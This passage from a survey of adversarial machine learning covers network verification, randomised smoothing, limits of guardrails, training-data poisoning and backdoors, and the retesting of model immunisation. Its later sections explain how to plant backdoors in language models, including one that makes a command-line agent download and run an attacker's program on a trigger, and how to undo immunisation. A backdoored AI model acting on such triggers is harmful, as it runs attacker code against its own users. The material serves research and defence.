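The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tracks a lowest and a highest value at each step. Both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so *a* − *b* lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and *u* and *v* each lie between 0 and 0.2. The lowest score these ranges allow is 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the method can't certify the input. But *u* and *v* can't both be positive, because *u* is positive only when *a* is larger than *b*, and *v* only when *b* is larger than *a*. The true lowest score is therefore 0.1, and the input is safe. The method failed because intervals don't record how *u* and *v* depend on each other.

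Linear bound propagation keeps some of that information by bounding each unit with straight lines. For *z* between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, *z*) is at most 0.1 + *z*/2. So *u* is at most 0.1 + (*a* − *b*)/2, and *v* is at most 0.1 + (*b* − *a*)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, *a* and *b* cancel, leaving *u* + *v* ≤ 0.2. The score is therefore at least 0.1, and the verifier certifies the input.

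In larger networks the straight lines are often too loose as well, so the verifier uses branch and bound, which splits a problem into easier cases. In the example, it could split on whether *a* is at least as large as *b*. If it is, *v* is zero, and if it isn't, *u* is zero, but the score is at least 0.1 either way. When a case remains undecided, the verifier splits it again, until it has either proved every case or found an input that the network gets wrong.

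Each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 30 such units could produce over a billion cases. Good bounds let the verifier dismiss most of them early, but bounds get looser as a network gets deeper. If a unit adds up 100 signals with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, its interval can be ten times as wide as each signal's. After three layers of such units, the intervals can be a thousand times as wide as at the input, even if the true range has hardly grown.

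Developers can train a network to keep its bounds tight, but this limits what the network can learn. According to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods as of 2019 had worked only on networks with up to about 100,000 internal values, and on networks that large only if they had been trained this way.

### The 2026 verification competition

Neural network verifiers have competed every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the July 2026 round. Thirteen tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

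The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. In the main track it settled 3,164 problems, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the code from their instructions in ordinary language.

One of the larger networks, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, although some of its verification problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. Newer designs are harder to verify. The vision transformers in the competition had just two or three layers and classified only about 60% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly, and their verification problems limited changes to one brightness level out of 255.

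The competition also used six image classifiers trained specifically for certification, which Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art. The table gives each classifier's results on 10,000 test images, with α,β-CROWN allowed 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet contains small photographs of 200 kinds of object.

| Images and L-infinity limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
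|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 2 levels, the wide CIFAR-10 network might well be more robust than the standard one. If every undecided image were safe, the wide network would score 74.6% and the standard network 72.6%. Nobody can tell without much more computing time, and Ladner and colleagues warn that verification is becoming a bottleneck for certified training.

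At the usual limit of 8 levels, the best certified accuracy is 35.49%, while the leading adversarially trained models keep about 74% under the attacks tried so far. Most of this gap comes from differences between the networks. The verifier left only 1.34% of images undecided, so the best certified network's true robust accuracy can't be above 36.83%. The certified networks are smaller, and the training that makes them easy to verify also makes them worse classifiers, with clean accuracy of only 57%.

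A certificate's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, NeuralSAT in fourth place had 94, and an unfinished tool, Agate, had 955. Rounding is also a problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but the computer running the network rounds its results. In the long term, the organisers aim to require each tool to write out its proofs so that others can check them.

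### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoided analysing the network at all. They turned an ordinary classifier *f* into a new classifier *g*, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here *η* is Gaussian noise, an independent random amount added to every pixel value, and *σ* sets its typical size. In words, *g* returns the class that *f* is most likely to choose once the noise is in place. To certify an image:

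1. Train *f* on noisy images in advance, so that it can recognise objects through the noise.
2. Make 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common answer as the candidate.
3. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often *f* gives the candidate answer.
4. From that count, calculate a lower bound *p* on the candidate's true probability, with 99.9% confidence.
5. If *p* is above ½, return the candidate along with the radius below. Otherwise abstain.

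$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

No change to the input with an L2 norm below *R* can alter *g*'s answer. Φ<sup>−1</sup>, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. When *σ* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.90, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is 1.28 and the radius *R* is 0.64. Raising *p* to 0.99 increases Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) to 2.33 and the radius to 1.16.

The proof rests on the fact that changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out which *f* would lose the most votes for a given *p*. It turns out to be a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the shift. Even then, after a change *δ* the winner's share of the vote is

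$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

With *σ* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.90, a change of size 0.4 still leaves the winner with at least 68% of the vote. At 0.64 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, so the certificate doesn't cover larger changes. Lecuyer and colleagues had earlier proved smaller radii using tools from differential privacy, a way of limiting what a model reveals about its training data. Cohen and colleagues showed that their own radius is the largest anyone can prove from *p* alone.

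The proof makes no assumptions about *f*, so it works for networks far too large for an exact verifier. However, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a run over 10,000 images could produce ten false certificates on average.

The number of copies also limits the radius. If *σ* is 0.5 and every copy gets the same answer, the largest radius the method can certify is 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000 and 1.91 with 100,000. Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds.

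In everyday use the system can classify without certifying, which needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds per image but abstained on 12% of normal ImageNet pictures, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. An attacker can make the system abstain by altering a picture until the vote is nearly tied, even though the change is within the certified radius and the certificate still holds.

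Choosing the noise level means trading clean accuracy for a larger radius. These are the ImageNet results from 2019:

| L2 radius | Noise level *σ* | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that enlarged the radii by combining smoothing with adversarial training. But these radii are small for an ImageNet-sized image. Changing every colour value in a 224 × 224 image by one level out of 255 is a change with an L2 norm of 1.52, three times the radius in the first row.

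### Are small changes the right thing to certify?

Real attackers can use stickers or new camera angles, so they don't have to stay inside a small L2 radius. Carlini and colleagues defend such limits on the grounds that failure under tiny changes predicts failure under realistic ones. This is a good reason to test models with tiny changes, but a weaker argument for certificates, because a model certified against tiny changes may still fail under other attacks.

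The certified region can also have other shapes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* covers smoothing methods that allow larger changes in some directions than in others, and other researchers have certified classifiers against stickers of limited size. But progress towards certifying against realistic changes is slow. One set of problems in the 2026 competition tests whether a classifier keeps its answer when a camera moves, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

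The objection is much weaker for control systems, which may have only a handful of inputs. Another set of competition problems covers nine control tasks, each described by two to six numbers. The verifier must prove that a safety condition holds for every state within the system's stated bounds, not just for states close to a few examples. If the model of the physical system is accurate, such a certificate covers every state the controller should encounter. It doesn't cover poisoned training data, which needs separate certificates.

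### Detecting altered inputs

A classifier that can't label an altered image correctly might still be able to detect and reject it. Carlini and Wagner had broken ten such detectors by 2017, but a better one might still have been possible. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that if a robust detector exists, so does a robust classifier.

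Suppose a detector labels an original image correctly and, for every altered version within distance *ε*, either gives the right label or rejects the image. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to *ε*/2:

1. Run the detector on the image received. If the detector accepts it, use its label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search every image within *ε*/2 of the one received until the detector accepts one, and use that label.

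The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original image, which is within *ε*/2 of the altered one. If the search finds another image first, that image is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* from the original, and the detector gives the right label to everything it accepts within that distance. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

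The result also holds in reverse, so detection and classification are equally hard, apart from a factor of two in distance and the computation needed for the search. The search takes so much computation that nobody could run the classifier in practice. Tramèr still thinks the result is informative, because the classifier needs no extra training data, and a shortage of data seemed to be what held robust classifiers back. The claim about data rests on evidence from existing methods and has not been proved. Later scaling studies found that larger networks also help, but the construction uses its extra computation to classify an image, and nobody has shown that this can add much robustness.

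Tramèr used the result to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For twelve of the detectors, the claims implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One group claimed 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against L2 changes of 2.9. That would mean a slow classifier could reach 75% against changes of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another group claimed success on MNIST against changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the 14 had been tested only against static attacks, so the most likely explanation is that the tests were too weak.

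Certified defences fit the theory closely. The best certified classifier Tramèr considered had 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4 levels, and a certified detector had 37% at 8 levels. The result doesn't apply to stickers, because the usual measure of their size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, which the proof requires.

### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

Developers of language models want to stop every harmful prompt, including prompts unlike any they have seen. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that no finite set of guardrails (rules, filters and other checks on what a system accepts or releases) can do this. Vassilev, who also led NIST's reference work on attacks, published the final version in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

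The argument treats prompts as strings of any length, so there are infinitely many. It assumes that a policy blocks infinitely many of them, since anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by putting a harmless request in front. It also treats a guardrail as a computation, specifically a checker that accepts a statement only when given a valid proof of it.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic always leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev adapts a 1974 version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the lengths of computer programs:

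1. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Write a program that goes through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
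4. This program consists of a fixed part plus about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits to store *n*. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the total is about 10,020 bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would output a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can output. So it never succeeds, and the checker can't prove any of these true statements.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. NIST announced the result on 9 June 2026, concluding that there will always be a way to prompt an AI system into ignoring its rules.

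The conclusion doesn't follow from the proof. The statement that the checker can't prove is about how far a prompt can be compressed, and a filter can block the prompt without this information. Every prompt in the proof belongs to the set that Vassilev defines as the prompts the policy blocks. The program in step 3 also has to go through that set, which assumes that a computer can recognise its members. A filter that rejects every prompt is a counterexample to the broad claim. It is useless, but no adversarial prompt gets past it, so any theorem of this kind must also require that the system accept legitimate requests.

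A further theorem deals with real models, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a developer could in principle store the right verdict for each one. Vassilev is right that nobody could test them all, but this is a limit on resources and does not depend on Gödel's work. The proof also has a gap. If *n* is large enough, short programs can output every blocked prompt, and the statement in step 1 is false. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove this false statement as a case of the theorem, although the theorem is about truths that cannot be proved.

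NIST's practical advice is better founded than the theorem, because the long record of broken defences is enough to justify it. NIST recommends that developers keep paying testers to look for new adversarial prompts, update the guardrails after each discovery, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. How much the updates help has to be measured, and Vassilev says only that adding known attacks to a policy "may be effective".

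### Which policies a filter can enforce

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a more precise limit for filters on a model's outputs. They call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists only when some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it.

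Such an algorithm can serve as the filter, which proves one direction. Conversely, given an exact filter, an algorithm can judge any text by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce it and then running the filter on that prompt. The search always ends, because the model can produce every text.

A ban on certain phrases passes this test, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a file does not, because no algorithm can work out what every possible program will do. Any filter for a policy that fails the test misjudges infinitely many texts, and one that never lets a forbidden text through must block infinitely many permitted ones. Such a filter could still hardly ever make a mistake in practice because, as Amer and colleagues stress, the result sets no minimum on the average error rate.

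*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that for some language models, though not necessarily all, no efficient prompt filter exists, given standard kinds of cryptographic assumption. In *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had earlier made a similar argument about undecidability. They also described attackers who combine several permitted answers into something harmful, which even an exact filter would miss if it judged one output at a time.

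None of these limits contradicts the certificates for image classifiers. Each certificate proves that one image's label stays the same under a bounded set of changes, a property that a computer can check. For the common kinds of network, an exact verifier can always settle the question given enough time, so a timeout means only that the computation needed more time. Undecidability arises only when the texts are unbounded and the policy depends on something like what a program will do.

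Some policies on language models can therefore still be enforced exactly. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can stop a running program just before it deletes a file, even though no filter could have predicted the deletion from the code in every case. This is one reason to build guarantees into the system around a model. It is harder to prove that no prompt will ever produce harmful text, because there is no statement to prove until someone defines "harmful" exactly.

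## 2006 to 2026: Poisoned training data, backdoors and harmful fine-tuning

A proof about a finished model offers little protection if an attacker chose what the model learned. Barreno and colleagues included attacks on training data in their 2006 taxonomy, and the attack on SpamBayes soon showed that training on lists of ordinary words could make a spam filter useless. Attackers have since learned to design poisoned examples mathematically, make their effects appear only when a trigger is present, and place them on web pages that developers collect for training.

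### Calculating the worst training example

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Only training examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect its position, so one well-placed example can move it a long way. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed where to place such an example.

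Their attacker can add an example with a chosen label but can't touch the existing data. The attacker also knows the learning algorithm and the training set. Biggio and colleagues call knowledge of the training set generally unrealistic, but a real attacker could collect similar data and use that instead. The attack looks for the example *x<sub>c</sub>* that does the most damage:

$$\max_{x_c}\sum_k \max\big(0,\;1-y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\big)$$

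Here *f<sub>x<sub>c</sub></sub>* is the SVM trained with the poisoned example included, and the sum is its loss on separate examples *x<sub>k</sub>* with labels *y<sub>k</sub>* of 1 or −1. The attack starts with a copy of a normal example with the wrong label. It then repeatedly retrains the SVM, calculates how the loss would change if the poisoned example moved slightly, and moves the example in the direction that raises the loss. Each move changes the model, unlike in evasion, where the model stays fixed.

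A single poisoned image raised the error rate in telling apart pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabelling an image without altering it did much less harm. The training sets had only 100 images, so one image had far more influence than it would in a modern dataset.

This kind of attack is measured by the accuracy lost across all inputs, and a developer who checks accuracy before release may well notice it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured similar general damage in language models. The harm to predictions on clean text grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share of the training data. Later experiments showed that backdoors work differently.

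### BadNets

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted in training, that a chosen trigger switches on. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg considered a customer who pays someone else to train a neural network. The customer chooses the network's design, supplies the data and tests the result on private examples. A malicious trainer can do anything in between, including adding training examples, changing the settings and editing the weights by hand.

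Gu and colleagues mainly added training images with a trigger and a wrong label. Their traffic-sign network classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on normal images fell by less than 1%.

Evaluating a backdoor therefore requires two scores: the attack success rate on inputs with the trigger, and clean accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on inputs without it. A network that classified every sign as a speed limit would have a perfect attack success rate, but the customer would reject it for its low clean accuracy.

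Gu and colleagues also retrained a backdoored network for American signs to recognise Swedish ones. The new network still did 25% worse on average when the trigger was present. They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples, because a network is supposed to recognise and respond to features of its input.

### Poison with correct labels

In BadNets, a person checking the training data could spot a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Clean-label poisoning leaves no such errors to spot. The attacker contributes images but doesn't control their labels, which are correct.

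Shafahi and colleagues described a version of this attack in 2018. Suppose the attacker wants a model to mistake a particular photograph of a fish for a dog. The attacker slightly alters a photograph of a dog so that it still looks like a dog but produces almost the same signals inside the network as the fish. Someone then labels it "dog". A network that learns to classify this image as a dog tends to classify the fish as a dog too. The attack succeeds if the model gets that one fish wrong while its overall accuracy stays normal. In 2019, Turner and colleagues described backdoors that also use correctly labelled images.

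*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) cites evidence that test settings can greatly affect the success rates of data poisoning attacks, but warns that future attackers may adapt and succeed more often.

### Buying domains and posting comments

An attacker also has to get the poisoned data into a training set. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and change the pictures, but not the captions. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images, at about $60. This estimate covers access to the dataset and doesn't measure damage to a model. A dataset's publisher can block the attack by listing a cryptographic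 fingerprint for each image, although this also rejects pictures that a website has only resized.

Text is easier to plant, because many websites let strangers comment. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a poisoned comment would reach a language model's training data. They found comment systems on 3.4% of pages in a large web crawl. They then simulated planting comments, without changing the real sites. Of the simulated comments, 71.9% survived when the pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the developer's filters. Multiplying the three rates gives the share of crawled pages through which a planted comment would reach the training data, about 0.13%.

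At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset must try to poison about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The same analysis ruled out advertisements as a way to insert poison, because their content doesn't appear in the extracted text.

### Why 250 documents were enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. Until then, researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share, which would make large models safer because 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text to plant.

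They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and some additional smaller models on half or double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. It was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger, a behaviour that is harmless but easy to measure. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable text is, with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by 50.

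With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents weren't enough. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, and that this offsets the extra clean data in their training sets.

The pattern also held for a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

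The largest model in these experiments was much smaller than today's leading models, and the behaviour tested, producing gibberish, is a simple one. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive the later stages of realistic training.

### From gibberish to running commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make a command-line agent download and run an attacker's program whenever it saw a trigger. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into agents using only clean data, in three stages: training on example conversations, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

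Some poisoned documents showed conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a software change, and these worked much better. Hu and colleagues think the model learned the rule as a fact, which the clean conversations never contradicted.

They used two kinds of trigger, a rare string of characters and any file path containing a certain company's name. This table gives the share of prompts on which the prose version worked at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three runs:

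| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path with the company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

About half of individual attempts on the largest model succeeded with the file-path trigger. Models trained without poison never produced the command. File paths are particularly worrying as triggers because the victim's own computer supplies them, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything after training. But success rates varied widely between runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle-sized model with the same trigger.

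The 250-document result didn't carry over to these agents. In all five runs with 250 documents, the finished agent never ran the command. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model ran it on 1.4% of prompts. The number of documents didn't predict success well either. With 50,000 documents, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8%, but a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens reached only 0.8%. Hu and colleagues ran each of these smaller experiments only once, so luck may explain some of the difference. Still, the results don't support the claim that 250 documents are enough to plant any backdoor in any model.

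### Filtering, trigger detection and retraining

Filters that discard unusual training examples work best against attackers who don't try to evade them. In the SpamBayes tests, the RONI filter caught the crude dictionary attack but missed most of the focused attack. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang later reported that stronger poisoning attacks got past such filters. The web filters that Graf and colleagues tested barely distinguished poisoned pages from clean ones, passing 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments.

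Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. Rewriting removed gibberish triggers, but about two-thirds of false claims written in natural prose survived. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison is also natural prose, but they added it directly to the training data and did not test it against filters or rewriting.

Defenders can also search the finished model for a trigger. Neural Cleanse and similar tools use gradients to look for a small pattern that produces the same wrong answer on many inputs. This method suits triggers such as a fixed sticker or word, but the search is harder when the trigger is a writing style or a file path that might appear in any legitimate request.

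Retraining on clean data has had mixed results. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, but clean preference training then disabled it. Clean training slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor. However, Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor was just as strong after preference training and reinforcement learning. Their attacker knew nothing about the developer's training recipe, so an attacker who did might do even better. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether retraining has removed a backdoor.

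### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no detector can find every backdoor. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it.

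Their simplest construction uses a digital signature, a string of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component to the model that treats a few unimportant digits of the application as a signature on the rest, and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help anyone make a new one.

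A bank that inspected the model's internals could notice the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore built a stronger backdoor for two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. The company trains the model correctly on unaltered data, but takes the random numbers used in training from a doctored source. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. If they are right, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, even with access to the weights and the training data. Nobody has proved the same for the large networks now in use.

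The result also limits robustness certificates. An efficient verifier that never issues a false certificate must reject a backdoored model in which every input has an adversarial example. If no efficient program can distinguish that model from an honestly trained, robust one, the verifier must almost always reject the robust model too.

The bank has some options that don't rely on detection. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure. It could also add noise to each application, as in randomised smoothing, but this works only if the bank knows how large the attacker's changes can be. Further training may not help, since the signature backdoor survives it.

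An attacker who can only poison data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, so poisoning can't implant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender couldn't reconstruct.

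The defender needs examples of the trigger, which may become available only after an attack. The theorem also assumes that the poisoned examples resemble the inputs that later set off the backdoor, so it doesn't directly cover Hu and colleagues' documents, which describe the rule in prose.

### A certificate from a thousand votes

A developer can limit the effect of each poisoned example instead of trying to find it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a defence in which many models learn from separate slices of the data and vote on each answer.

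1. Calculate a number between 1 and 1,000 from the contents of each training example, using a fixed formula, and put the example in that slice.
2. Train one model on each slice, with a procedure that always gives the same result for the same data.
3. For each new input, return the answer with the most votes.

Suppose 600 models vote "cat", 300 vote "dog" and the rest vote for other animals. An inserted example goes into one slice and leaves the other 999 unchanged, so it can change at most one vote. The worst change is from "cat" to "dog", which narrows the lead by two. After *m* insertions, "cat" has at least 600 − *m* votes and "dog" at most 300 + *m*. With 149 insertions the result is still 451 to 449. With 150 it could be a tie, which "dog" might win, since *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes a tie-break that simply picks whichever class comes first in the list.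 In general, if the winner has *n*<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up *n*<sub>2</sub>, the answer is safe against

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions, where the brackets mean rounding down. Deletions count in the same way. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in another slice, so the certificate covers only 74 alterations.

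The proof makes no assumption about how the poisoned data is designed, so adapting to the defence doesn't help the attacker. It can also cover backdoors, though *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this requires a trigger that wouldn't fool the models if they were trained without poisoned data.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model sees so little data. Dividing CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into 1,000 slices leaves 50 images per model, or about five of each kind of object. Using fewer slices makes each model more accurate, but each poisoned model then has a larger share of the vote. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, where digits are easy to learn, but against only nine on CIFAR-10.

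Training 1,000 models on a thousandth of the data each can take about as much computation as training one model on all of it, but the developer has to store all 1,000 and run every one for each answer. The winning answer would need a lead of at least 501 votes to withstand 250 poisoned documents, and those votes would come from language models that had each learned from a small fraction of the text. A method called finite aggregation improves the guarantees by using each example to train several models. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, if its conjecture is true, no method can beat these voting methods by more than a constant factor, provided that the voting methods use the most data-efficient learner available.

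### What model immunisation promises

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and continue the training, and a small amount of harmful data can quickly undo the model's safety training. Model immunisation changes the weights before release so that harmful training fails. The model should still do its normal job, and honest users should still be able to adapt it.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) distinguishes strong resistance, where no amount of harmful training succeeds, from weak resistance, where training fails within a limited number of steps. Strong resistance is impossible against an attacker with unlimited data and computing power, who could discard the released weights and train a new model of the same design. A realistic claim of immunisation is therefore about how much data and computing power an attack would need.

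Most methods simulate an attacker and adjust the weights until the simulated attack fails. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) proposes slowing the attacker by changing the shape of the loss. The condition number is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. If these are 100 and 1, gradient descent must take small steps to stay stable in the sharpest direction, so each step removes at most 2% of the error in the flattest one.

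Researchers score immunisation with the similarity gap ratio (SGR):

$$\text{SGR}=\frac{U(M_{\text{original}})-U(M_{\text{immunised}})}{U(M_{\text{original}})}\times 100$$

*U* is how well a model performs the harmful task after the attacker has trained it. If an ordinary image generator reaches a similarity of 0.63 to an artist's style and an immunised one reaches 0.49, the SGR is about 22. Zero means no protection, and a negative score means the immunised model learned the task better than the original.

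### Immunised models retested

In November 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues published *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, which tested four immunization methods against attackers who departed from the simulated attack. They tested IMMA and MIMA on the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4, the condition-number method on the image classifier ResNet-18, and CLAMP on both. In place of harmful tasks, they used stand-ins such as imitating a living artist or identifying car models.

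| Method and task | What the attacker changed | SGR under the expected attack | SGR after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA, Thomas Kinkade's style | Higher learning rate | 18.43 | 0.75 |
| IMMA, Kelly McKernan's style | Different images and captions, slightly altered pixels | 23.57 | −1.53 |
| MIMA, average of four groups of artists | Higher learning rate | 20.77 | −5.30 |
| CLAMP, Thomas Kinkade's style | Rescaled weights that leave the outputs unchanged | 30.52 | 7.01 |
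| CLAMP, Kelly McKernan's style | Different images and captions, slightly altered pixels | 37.18 | 31.92 |
| CLAMP, car models | Higher learning rate | 38.05 | 23.19 |
| Condition number, kinds of flower | Different training algorithm | 5.61 | 0.93 |
| Condition number, makes and models of vehicle | Different training algorithm | 35.58 | 10.09 |

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and changing it takes no special skill. The original image generator learned the styles about equally well at either rate, so the SGR fell because the immunised generator had caught up. The condition-number method lost much of its effect against Adam, a common training algorithm that gives each parameter its own step size. Some protection survived, most clearly CLAMP's defence of McKernan's style.

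Li and colleagues also tried CLAMP on three language models with 1.5 to 2 billion parameters. After the expected attack, at most 4.81% of the models' responses were harmful. When the attacker added optimised text to the training requests, the figure rose to between 59.84% and 82.34%. The same text also made harmful training more effective on the models without CLAMP, but CLAMP's advantage largely disappeared.

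Preparing for these changes had limited success. Li and colleagues used five different captions to immunise a model with IMMA, but a caption that left out the artist's name still cut the SGR for Kinkade's style from 15.23 to 4.41. Simulating an attacker with the higher learning rate didn't restore the protection either.

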